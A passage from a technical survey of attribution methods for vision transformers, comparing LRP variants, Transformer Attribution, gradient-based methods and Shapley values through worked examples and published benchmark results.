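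Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need other values. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) used γ = 130 for the convolution and γ = 0.001 for the linear layers of a ViT-Base model with the same patch size. The γ-rule is practically the z+-rule at 130 and the ε-rule at 0.001, yet their method scored the same as AttnLRP in their own perturbation test (1.46 for both).

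The very large γ in the convolution may be less strange than it looks, because patches don't overlap and this γ only affects how a patch's relevance is spread over its own pixels. Apart from the effect of biases, the patch's total relevance stays the same, so anyone who needs only one score per patch can skip tuning it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the γ of the feed-forward layers, which affects how relevance moves between patches in every block below.

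### Relevance on position embeddings

A token enters the first block as the sum of an embedded patch and a position embedding, so LRP has to divide the token's relevance between the two. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods follow only the patch's share back to the image and drop the rest, which breaks conservation. Their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), applies the ε-rule to the addition. If the patch contributes $e$ to an entry of the token, the position embedding contributes $p$, and the entry has relevance $R$, then

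$$R(e) = \frac{e}{e+p+\varepsilon}\,R, \qquad R(p) = \frac{p}{e+p+\varepsilon}\,R$$

If the patch embedding contributes 0.6 and the position embedding contributes 0.2, a token's relevance of 0.4 splits into 0.3 for the patch and 0.1 for its position. Earlier methods drop the 0.1. If the position embedding contributes −0.5 instead, the shares are 2.4 and −2, so dropping the position's share can also make the patch look far more important than the whole token.

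Bakish and colleagues measured how much relevance the position embeddings hold in three sizes of DeiT. It came to 17% for the Tiny model, 22% for Small and 9% for Base. PA-LRP adds this relevance to the patch at the corresponding position, but only after discarding all negative entries:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(e_{id})^+ + \sum_d R(p_{id})^+$$

Some transformers encode position inside attention instead. Rotary embeddings, for example, rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these models, PA-LRP takes the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries and keys, assigns half of it to the rotation, and collects this half separately in each block. PA-LRP could not build on CP-LRP in this way, because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

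The tests on ImageNet masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. When the least relevant pixels go first, a higher area is better, and when the most relevant go first, a lower one is. Each cell gives AttnLRP's result and then PA-LRP's:

| Model | Least relevant first, predicted class | Least relevant first, true class | Most relevant first, predicted class | Most relevant first, true class |
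|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 43.8 / 50.1 | 37.5 / 42.6 | 2.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 50.7 / 53.5 | 45.1 / 47.9 | 10.5 / 9.1 | 9.8 / 8.5 |
| DeiT-Base | 52.2 / 55.0 | 47.5 / 50.2 | 10.8 / 9.9 | 8.0 / 9.2 |

PA-LRP did better in nine of the twelve comparisons. AttnLRP did better in both of the most-relevant-first tests on the Tiny model and in one of the two on Base, by at most 1.2 points.

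PA-LRP also matched human outlines of the objects slightly better. Mean intersection over union rose from 52.9 to 55.9 for Tiny, from 50.0 to 51.7 for Small and from 50.1 to 51.4 for Base. In the example heatmaps, the position's relevance covers most of a snake or a bird, while AttnLRP highlights a few patches. This would explain the mixed results, because covering the whole object protects it when the least relevant pixels are removed first but doesn't help to find the few patches that matter most.

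It is less clear that the position embeddings account for the improvement. The shares $R(e)$ and $R(p)$ always add up to the token's relevance, so running LRP only as far as the tokens that enter the first block, as in the `detach()` recipe for CP-LRP, already includes the position's share. With signed scores, PA-LRP would produce exactly the same heatmap. But PA-LRP also discards negative relevance, and the vision tests don't separate the effect of this from the effect of the position embeddings. On Llama 2, Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive relevance block by block, and PA-LRP then did worse than plain AttnLRP on three of four measures.

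Their theoretical example has a similar weakness. It uses a two-token model in which attention depends only on the distance between the tokens and the values are constants. Earlier LRP rules give both tokens a score of zero. Bakish and colleagues consider this unfaithful, but zero is a reasonable score for the tokens' content, because the output is the same whatever they contain.

The disagreement is about whether a patch includes its position embedding. Attention masking removes a patch together with its position, while painting over the pixels leaves the position embedding in place. Relevance on position embeddings should therefore count when comparing LRP with Shapley values based on masked tokens, but not when the Shapley values come from painted patches.

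### Merged patches, windows and cheaper attention

Hierarchical models change the grid of tokens itself. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the smallest version of *Swin Transformer* starts with patches of only 4 by 4 pixels and then merges them in three steps:

| Stage | Grid of tokens | Entries per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 96 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 384 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 768 |

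The model merges a 2 by 2 group of neighbours in the first stage by joining their four vectors into one of length 384, which a linear layer shortens to 192.

Full attention among 3,136 tokens would need 9.8 million query-key products per head. Swin confines attention to windows of 7 by 7 tokens, which reduces this to about 154,000. In every second block, it shifts the window borders three tokens down and to the right so that information can cross the old borders. Swin fills the incomplete windows this leaves at the edges by wrapping the grid around, so that the top row sits next to the bottom one, and masks attention between tokens that aren't neighbours in the image. It encodes position by adding a learned bias for each relative position to the attention logits, rather than by using position embeddings at the input. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to this bias or to the rest of the logit.

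The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) reduces computation through spatial reduction. Every token has a query, but a convolution shrinks the grid from which the model computes keys and values. With a stride of eight tokens in each direction, all 3,136 queries share 49 keys.

EfficientViT replaces the softmax with linear attention. A simple function $\phi$, such as one that sets negative entries to zero, acts on each query and key separately:

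$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

Neither sum depends on $i$, so the model computes both once and reuses them for every query. The amount of computation therefore grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically.

### HiLRP's four types of operation

Most of these steps are less foreign to LRP than they seem. Merging patches is a weighted sum, and cutting a grid into windows only moves tokens around. HiLRP, the method of Nishankar and colleagues, builds on this. It sorts every operation in a model into one of four types, each with its own rule:

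| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, patch merging, strided convolutions | ε-rule or γ-rule |
| Product of two activations | Queries with keys, attention weights with values | Hold one factor constant (default) or split equally |
| Normalization or gate | LayerNorm, softmax, the denominator in linear attention | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting into heads or windows, shifting, joining vectors | Relevance moves with the entry |

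Lee and Millan Arias had already broken models down into basic operations, though far more finely. Their software has rules for 47 tensor operations, which cover 99.92% of the steps in 15 models for images, text and sound. But none of the 15 was a Swin or PVT model, and a rule for a step does not guarantee that the step conserves relevance.

In HiLRP, patch merging and spatial reduction follow a single formula. A group of $n$ neighbouring tokens becomes one new token

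$$y = W\,\phi\big([a^{(1)};\dots;a^{(n)}]\big)$$

where the brackets join the vectors end to end and $\phi$ now stands for an optional normalization. Relevance passes back through $W$ by the rule for linear maps, through $\phi$ with its denominator held constant, and then returns to the token from which each entry came.

For patch merging, Nishankar and colleagues derive the z+-rule but use the γ-rule with γ = 0.25 in practice. Suppose four tokens contribute 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 to one entry of the merged token, and that entry has a relevance of 3. The z+-rule gives them 1.71, 0.86, 0.43 and 0. The γ-rule gives them 1.94, 0.97, 0.48 and −0.39. In spatial reduction, the convolution's patches can overlap, so one token may receive shares from several outputs, and its relevance is the sum of those shares.

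The formula they print for the γ-rule boosts positive weights, whereas that of Achtibat and colleagues boosts positive contributions. The two are equivalent when all activations are positive, but LayerNorm makes many of them negative. Suppose an activation of 1 has a weight of 3 and an activation of −1 has a weight of 2.9. The contributions are again 3 and −2.9, but both weights are positive, so boosting them by a quarter leaves the proportions of the contributions unchanged. The first input still gets 30 times the incoming relevance, as under the ε-rule, so in such cases the printed formula does not protect against noise.

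### The proof of conservation

The proof for linear maps swaps the order of two sums. With $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$, and $z_j$ for the sum of those contributions,

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j$$

Reindexing is the special case in which each output has a single input. Holding the right factors constant turns products and normalizations into linear maps too, so the same argument covers all four types. If every operation passes on the total it receives, any sequence of them does too. HiLRP therefore needs no new proof for a new architecture built from these operations. A model that mixes tokens in another way, such as the recurrence in state-space models, would need a fifth rule, but the existing four would not change.

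In high-precision calculations, the relevance totals before and after patch merging differed by about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. However, the proof leaves out biases. If $z_j$ includes a bias $b_j$, the inputs receive the fraction $(z_j - b_j)/z_j$ of the relevance, which can exceed one. For example, if the contributions add up to 3 and the bias is −2, the fraction is 3, so the total triples.

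Nishankar and colleagues also prove that if shifting the image shifts all the tokens together and leaves the output unchanged, the heatmap shifts with the image. Real Swin models don't meet this condition, because their window masks stay fixed to the image frame. When the researchers shifted images by whole windows on the smallest Swin model, the model's internal representations changed somewhat, but the heatmaps before and after still had a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a plain gradient map.

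### The check for missed normalization layers

If even one normalization layer is overlooked, the ordinary gradient through it reduces the total relevance to almost zero, as happens with LayerNorm under Gradient × Input, and the program reports no error.

HiLRP replaces the code of each normalization layer with a version that holds the denominator constant, but this is easy to get wrong in practice. The timm library, widely used for vision models, defines its own variants of these layers. A variant can inherit from the standard LayerNorm and still run its own code, so replacing the standard code has no effect on it. HiLRP therefore monitors a run of the model and stops if any layer that normalizes by statistics of its input was not replaced. It also records the total relevance at each stage to show where relevance is lost.

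### How much relevance reaches the pixels

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with an unmodified extension of AttnLRP, which uses ordinary gradients wherever it lacks a rule. The table gives the sum of all pixel scores divided by the logit, for 100 images per model. A value of 1 means exact conservation.

| Model | Extension of AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
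| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The extension fails on all five models, but its heatmaps still locate objects well because scores that sum to zero can be highest on the object. The zero sums reflect missing rules for normalization more than AttnLRP's rules for attention. A fairer comparison would use a version of AttnLRP with the same check for missed layers.

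HiLRP avoids both the zeros and the inflation, but it falls well short of full conservation. Even on Swin-B, nearly a quarter of the logit is missing at the pixels, and on EfficientViT-B1, 87% is missing. The pixel scores of these models are therefore not a complete breakdown of the prediction.

The researchers say that conservation is exact for tokens but only approximate for pixels because of the γ-rule in the patch embedding and in the convolutions that some models place before their first block. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that conservation holds for every value of γ. In the formula they print, the shares always add up to one, so γ alone could not cause any loss of relevance.

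Biases seem a likelier cause, since the convolutions in these models add many layers that can have them. They could also explain the exception that Nishankar and colleagues report for EfficientViT-B2, where relevance inflates sharply as γ approaches zero and recovers only at the largest value they tried. In the example with contributions of 3 and a bias of −2, the ε-rule triples the relevance, while a γ-rule that keeps the bias in its denominator multiplies it by 2.1 at γ = 0.25. One could test this explanation by setting all biases to zero, as Arras and colleagues suggest for checking an implementation, and seeing whether the sums return to 1.

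HiLRP also requires tuning γ. It uses 0.25 everywhere except in EfficientViT's convolutions, where it uses 0.05. Achtibat and colleagues did nearly the opposite, using the larger value for the convolution. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that γ affects how well the heatmap locates objects in every model they tested, and that theory does not determine the right value. They propose choosing γ for each layer to conserve relevance, but have not implemented this yet.

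### The MobileViT exception

Nishankar and colleagues leave one model, MobileViT-v2, out of the conservation results. Its attention fits the four types, but the layers around it cause trouble. They name three: convolutions that process each channel separately, gates that scale whole channels, and a normalization that covers the entire image at once. They expect simple rules to work for the convolutions and gates. (Their definitions already list gates under normalization, so fitting one of the four types evidently doesn't ensure that a layer works in practice.)

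The normalization in MobileViT-v2 is the harder problem. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of one token's entries, so this step spreads relevance only within that token. MobileViT-v2 subtracts a mean taken over all positions in the image, which makes every position depend on every other, so a rule that conserves relevance has to spread some of it across the whole image. Holding this mean constant, as the researchers do with LayerNorm's denominator, made the heatmaps worse at locating objects and did not improve conservation, so they dropped the idea.

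## Combining relevance with attention maps and gradients

CP-LRP, AttnLRP and HiLRP all try to carry relevance through every layer down to the image. An older and widely used method, Transformer Attribution, uses LRP only to score the attention weights in each block, then multiplies the scored attention maps together to find which patches the class token drew on. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced it in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), presented it at CVPR in 2021, and later gave it this name.

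### Attention rollout

The idea of multiplying attention maps comes from attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed for language models. Since the tokens in later blocks are already mixtures of others, rollout traces these mixtures back to the input. It averages a block's attention matrices over the heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ for the residual connection, halves the sum so that every row still adds up to one, and multiplies the results for all $B$ blocks:

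$$\hat A^{(b)} = \tfrac12\,\bar A^{(b)} + \tfrac12\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(B)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Block 1 is closest to the image, and the class token's row of the product contains the patch scores. If the class token's row in block 2 has an entry of 0.3 for patch 1, and patch 1's row in block 1 has an entry of 0.2 for patch 2, this path adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the score of patch 2.

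Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13).

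Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection matter equally in every block. It also shares the limits of raw attention weights, such as giving the same map for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore treats rollout as showing how attention routes information to the class token, regardless of which class the model predicts.

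### Relevance times gradient

Transformer Attribution keeps the multiplication but puts class-specific scores in place of the attention weights:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and propagate it backwards, using the z+-rule in linear layers.
2. For each attention matrix $A$, record the relevance $R^A$ of its weights and the gradient $\nabla A$ of the class score with respect to them.
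3. Multiply the two entry by entry, set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection.
5. Multiply the matrices of all the blocks and read off the class token's row.

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{A^{(b)}}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(B)} \cdots \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

Here $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry.

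Step 1 includes a correction for residual additions and for products of two activations. It rescales the relevance of the two inputs so that their totals have the same sign and add up to the incoming relevance. In a matrix product, the plain rule would give each factor the full incoming relevance, but the correction gives each factor half, as AttnLRP does. The rescaling controls only the total for each input, so large positive and negative scores can remain within one input.

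### One block, two patches and a class token

Consider a block with two attention heads. To keep the numbers small, let every value be a single number, let the class token's value be zero, and let the logit be the sum of the two heads' outputs for the class token. The gradient for an attention weight is then simply the value it multiplies:

| | Head 1, patch 1 | Head 1, patch 2 | Head 2, patch 1 | Head 2, patch 2 |
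|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value, and so gradient | 4 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Relevance of the weight | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Relevance times gradient | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 2. Since LRP starts from 1 instead of 2 and the values take half the relevance, each weight's relevance is a quarter of its contribution. Averaging the last row over the heads gives 1.025 for patch 1 and 0.25 for patch 2. Adding the identity makes the class token's row 1, 1.025 and 0.25.

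Suppose patch 1 has an entry of 0.4 for patch 2 in the previous block, and all other off-diagonal entries are zero. Multiplying the matrices adds 1.025 · 0.4 = 0.41 to the score of patch 2, raising it to 0.66.

The second column of the table shows a flaw. In head 1, patch 2 lowers the logit, so its relevance and gradient are both negative, but their product is positive and step 3 keeps it. In a real head, each value has many entries and the two signs can differ, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

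### Results at the time

Chefer and colleagues tested ViT-Base on ImageNet. They measured how well the maps matched human outlines of objects (mean intersection over union) and how accuracy changed as they masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels:

| Method | Overlap with outlines (higher is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
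| Attention in the last block | 46.4 | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Attention rollout | 55.4 | 53.1 | 20.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.8 | 41.5 | 34.1 |
| LRP down to the pixels | 32.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| LRP down to the last attention matrix | 57.9 | 50.5 | 19.6 |
| Transformer Attribution | 62.0 | 54.2 | 17.0 |

Grad-CAM, which comes from convolutional networks, weights feature maps by the gradient of the class score. Here it used the last block's attention maps. Transformer Attribution performed best in every comparison. LRP down to the pixels performed poorly, but it used older rules without the corrections in CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

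The other main argument for the method was that its maps depend on the class. In photographs with two animals, the method highlighted a different animal for each class, while the LRP maps hardly changed. Explaining the true class instead of the predicted one also improved both masking scores, to 55.0 and 16.0.

A later test supports this much less strongly. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) compared each method's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of patches. On ViT-Base, Transformer Attribution scored 0.027 and Grad-CAM 0.262. Some overlap is reasonable because the runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, but Grad-CAM's maps differed more on the same pairs.

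### Leaving LRP out

A few months later, the same three researchers removed the LRP step. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply the gradient by the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot A^{(b)}\big)^+$$

The remaining steps are the same for a standard vision transformer. Later papers call this version GenAtt. It is much easier to program because it needs only the attention weights and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a rule for every layer. GenAtt also has rules for attention between two sets of tokens, such as an image and a question about it.

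On ViT-Base, GenAtt scored 54.6 with the least relevant pixels masked first and 17.3 with the most relevant masked first. It did slightly better than Transformer Attribution on one test and slightly worse on the other. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary even for models that use only self-attention.

The worked example suggests why so little changed. The relevance of each attention weight in that example is the weight times its gradient, divided by 4, so Transformer Attribution uses the gradient twice, while GenAtt uses it once. GenAtt gives the two patches 1.1 and 0.2 instead of 1.025 and 0.25. It also avoids the sign problem, because attention weights are never negative and a negative gradient always leads to a score of zero. In a deep network, relevance and gradients pass through the layers by different rules, so they can differ more.

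An ablation in the original paper supports this. When Chefer and colleagues kept the relevance but replaced the gradient with the attention weights, the overlap with human outlines fell from 62.0 to 59.9 and both masking scores got worse by more than a point. The gradient thus contributed more than LRP did. But this method uses LRP only to help weight attention maps, so GenAtt's success is weak evidence about how well LRP can trace a logit back to the image.

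### What the scores no longer tell

Under CP-LRP, the two patches in the example would get 2.2 and −0.2, which add up to the logit of 2. Both of Chefer's methods instead score patch 2 as mild support for the class. They clip negative values in every head and block, so a patch that counts against the class can at best get a low score, like a patch with no influence.

The scores also lack a fixed unit. A path through two blocks multiplies two gradients, while a direct path contains only one. Doubling all the weights in the classification layer of the two-block example doubles every logit and every gradient, so the model still chooses the same class. The score of patch 1 rises from 1.025 to 2.05, but the score of patch 2 rises from 0.66 to 2.14, because its indirect part quadruples. Patch 2 now ranks above patch 1, although their shares of the logit haven't changed.

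This effect is probably smaller in real models. Chefer and colleagues observe that multiplying by gradients usually makes the entries small compared with the identity matrix, so paths with several gradients contribute little. In the original ablation, the last block alone reached an overlap of 59.9, only two points below the full method.

The maps also have limited resolution, with only one number per patch. The software interpolates between these numbers, so the heatmap looks smooth, but it contains no information about which pixels within a patch mattered. LRP can provide that information.

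### LibraGrad

LayerNorm and attention distort ordinary gradients in transformers. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) corrects the gradients before any explanation method uses them. It makes the same three changes to the backward pass that turn Gradient × Input into CP-LRP for a vision transformer.

Whether LibraGrad conserves anything depends on the method that uses its gradients. With FullGrad, which also credits every bias $b$ in the network, the total is exact:

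$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_b b\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}$$

On seven large models, these scores differed from the output by 0.0 on average, compared with 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216 for CP-LRP. This is partly because FullGrad includes the biases' contribution, which LRP scores on the input leave out.

The best explanations came from a variant without this property. FullGrad+ also adds up the Gradient × Input scores of every layer. In a model without biases, each layer's scores would already sum to the output, so the grand total would be the output times the number of layers. The table shows averages over the same models (without SigLIP for GenAtt, because that model has no class token). Higher is better in every column, including deletion:

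| Method | Deletion, ordinary gradients | Deletion, LibraGrad | Segmentation, ordinary gradients | Segmentation, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| GenAtt | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that transformers may not need specialised attribution methods once the gradients are correct. The deletion results support this conclusion, since corrected FullGrad+ beat corrected GenAtt on all six models that both could explain. But on segmentation, GenAtt did better on three of the six.

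Most of the improvement came from correcting LayerNorm, as it had for Ali and colleagues. On one model, EVA2-S, the deletion score of FullGrad+ fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the LayerNorm correction and to 65.2 without the attention correction. Omitting the correction for GELU-type activations made almost no difference.

### Two methods from 2026

Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP), which Jo and colleagues published in April 2026, returns to attention rollout and steers it with Grad-CAM. It scales the Grad-CAM scores of the patches to lie between 0 and 1 and gives the class token a 1. With $d_j$ for the resulting score of token $j$, each block's matrix becomes

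$$T_{ij} = \frac{(\bar A_{ij} + I_{ij})\,d_j}{\sum_k (\bar A_{ik} + I_{ik})\,d_k}$$

Every row sums to 1, so the class token always distributes a total of 1, whether the logit is 2 or 20. DAP therefore conserves a total from block to block, but not the model's output. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score gets no relevance, however much attention it receives.

Jo and colleagues tested four model sizes on 800 images. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better) and then the deletion score (lower is better):

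| Model | Transformer Attribution | Grad-CAM | DAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.542 / 0.162 | 0.494 / 0.211 | 0.510 / 0.200 |
| ViT-Small | 0.643 / 0.243 | 0.689 / 0.205 | 0.696 / 0.209 |
| ViT-Base | 0.703 / 0.309 | 0.748 / 0.248 | 0.755 / 0.249 |
| ViT-Large | 0.632 / 0.609 | 0.795 / 0.383 | 0.798 / 0.398 |

DAP beats Transformer Attribution on the three larger models and loses on the smallest. But its results are so close to those of plain Grad-CAM that most of its advantage seems to come from the Grad-CAM scores rather than from propagating them through attention.

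*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti et al., July 2026) presents GradSkip. The method starts at the last block, where each patch gets relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its activations times their gradients. Working backwards through the blocks, it gives more weight to heads with large gradients and concentrated attention, and estimates how much relevance should bypass attention through each block's residual connection. After each block, it rescales the scores to sum to 1.

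Rescaling enforces conservation here, so the total relevance stays the same whatever the intermediate propagation rules do. This total does not equal the logit. Taking absolute values also gives evidence against the class the same weight as evidence for it.

Two details of GradSkip's published formulas are puzzling. The method rescales each block's gradients by a common factor, meant to bring the scores closer to the exact total that LibraGrad achieves with FullGrad, but every later formula divides by a sum containing the same factor, so it cancels. GradSkip also leaves out the class token. If a model predicts from that token, the logit doesn't depend on the last block's output patch tokens, so their gradients are zero and the starting formula divides zero by zero. The code presumably takes the gradients from an earlier point.

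The reported results are strong. On ViT-Base and ImageNet, with removed pixels set to the mean colour:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Pointing Game | Billions of operations per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSkip | 0.45 | 0.868 | 69 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.29 | 0.768 | 378 |
| AttnLRP | 0.29 | 0.484 | 67 |

Buratti and colleagues chose GradSkip's two settings using the same kind of score on ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images. With one setting at zero, insertion minus deletion falls to 0.37, still well above the other two methods' scores. The Pointing Game result for AttnLRP is far below the 78% that Nishankar and colleagues measured on ViT-Base, so the implementation or its settings probably differed.

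### What "LRP" means in a results table

Transformer Attribution is easy to mistake for LRP because it contains an LRP step. Buratti and colleagues describe it as an initial adaptation of LRP to vision transformers. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of heatmap methods, even lists GenAtt under relevance propagation, although GenAtt has no LRP step.

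The label "LRP" means different things even in Chefer's two papers. In the original paper, the "LRP" column refers to propagation down to the pixels with the older rules. In the follow-up, the "LRP" column repeats the numbers that the original gave for "partial LRP", which stops at the last attention matrix. On ViT-Base, the score for masking the most relevant pixels first is 41.9 under the first meaning and 19.6 under the second.

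A row marked "LRP" in a benchmark of vision transformers may therefore stand for either of these, for Transformer Attribution, or for a newer method such as CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Labels for the same method also vary between papers. LibraGrad's tables list CP-LRP as "AliLRP", while GradSkip's list it as "AH+LN" and Transformer Attribution as "Chefer1". The citation or the code identifies the method more reliably than the label, so readers need to check one of them before drawing conclusions from published comparisons of SHAP with "LRP".

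## How far the theory behind each method carries

Shapley values rest on axioms and LRP on conservation, yet the two can disagree about a single attention head. Take a head in which the class token attends to itself and to two patches, A and B. Each value is a single number:

| Token | Attention logit | Softmax weight before normalization | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
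| Patch A | 0.69 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Patch B | 0.69 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The output for the class token is (1 · 0 + 2 · 5 + 2 · 0)/5 = 2. Patch B adds nothing to the numerator, but it takes two fifths of the attention. Without B, patch A would get two thirds of the attention and the output would rise to 3.33. B can therefore count as irrelevant, because its value is zero, or as evidence against the output, because it draws attention away from A.

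### The same head under each method

For the Shapley values, A and B are the players and the class token is always present. Attention masking removes a missing patch from both the numerator and the denominator. Zeroing the patch's embedding (in a model without offsets) sets its key and value to zero, so its logit becomes 0 and its weight before normalization becomes 1. The last column adds an artificial removal that zeroes only the value and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

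| | Attention masking | Zeroed embedding | Zeroed value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A | 10/3 = 3.33 | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Output with B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of A | 2.67 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Shapley value of B | −0.67 | −0.25 | 0 |

Under attention masking, A adds 3.33 to the output if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, averaging 2.67. B adds 0 if it comes first and lowers the output by 1.33 if it comes second, averaging −0.67.

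CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Each patch gets its weight times its value, which is 0.4 · 5 = 2 for A and 0.4 · 0 = 0 for B. These match the Shapley values in the last column, so within one head, CP-LRP computes exact Shapley values for a game in which a missing patch keeps its attention weight. The match does not hold for a whole network, because later layers transform the values non-linearly.

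AttnLRP takes more steps:

1. The only non-zero product of a weight and a value is A's, which is 2. A's value gets half of it and A's attention weight gets the other half, so each has a relevance of 1.
2. The softmax rule gives A's logit 0.69 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.42 and B's logit 0.69 · (0 − 0.4) = −0.28. The class token's logit is zero and gets nothing. The logits' relevance adds up to 0.14, and the softmax's bias absorbs the other 0.86.
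3. Each logit's relevance splits equally between a query and a key. The class token's query gets 0.07 in total, A's key 0.21 and B's key −0.14.
4. Adding A's value and key gives A a relevance of 1.21. B has −0.14.

The table adds Gradient × Input and the effect of removing one patch at a time with attention masking:

| Method | Patch A | Patch B | Class token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, attention masking | 2.67 | −0.67 | – | 2 |
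| Shapley values, zeroed embedding | 2.25 | −0.25 | – | 2 |
| CP-LRP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.21 | −0.14 | 0.07 | 1.14 |
| Gradient × Input | 2.83 | −0.55 | 0.28 | 2.55 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 2 | −1.33 | – | 0.67 |

CP-LRP conserves the output but misses B's effect. AttnLRP gives B a negative score but loses 43% of the relevance. Its score for B is about a fifth of the Shapley value under attention masking. The score is so small because AttnLRP halves the relevance at both products, which leaves B with a quarter of its Gradient × Input score.

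Gradient × Input comes closest to the Shapley values under attention masking, even though its attributions sum to a total that is wrong by more than a quarter. This result doesn't justify using it on a whole transformer, because LayerNorm would cancel nearly all of that total.

### Axioms need a value function

All three pairs of Shapley values for this head satisfy Shapley's axioms. The axioms determine a unique answer only after someone chooses how to handle a missing patch, and B scores −0.67, −0.25 or 0 depending on that choice. The axiom that players without influence score 0 doesn't settle the choice, because B has no influence in one of the three games but has some in the other two.

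In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object more broadly that the game-theoretic formulation gives explanations mathematical properties that people may not want, and that it doesn't match how people use the results. They would restrict Shapley values to narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

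The disagreement extends to the choice between Shapley-based methods. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Najmi compared several versions of the Shapley value in 2020 and gave an example in which SHAP and integrated gradients differ. They noted that it is unclear which of the two is correct.

For a vision transformer, stating the game can answer part of this criticism. "Revealing patch B in a random order lowers this output by 0.67 on average, with attention masking" is a precise statement that anyone can check by running the head. The objection still holds in that few users need this average. A radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis would change without a marker in the corner of the X-ray needs the effect of removing that particular marker.

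### Patches that matter only sometimes

Three papers from 2023 use formal logic to criticize exact Shapley values. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal rule that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

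A function of two binary features shows the conflict. Suppose its output is 0 if the first feature is off and the second is on, and 1 otherwise. In the input we want to explain, both features are on, so the output is 1. Having the first feature on is enough to guarantee this output, but having the second on is not. The only minimal rule therefore leaves out the second feature, which makes it irrelevant in the logical sense.

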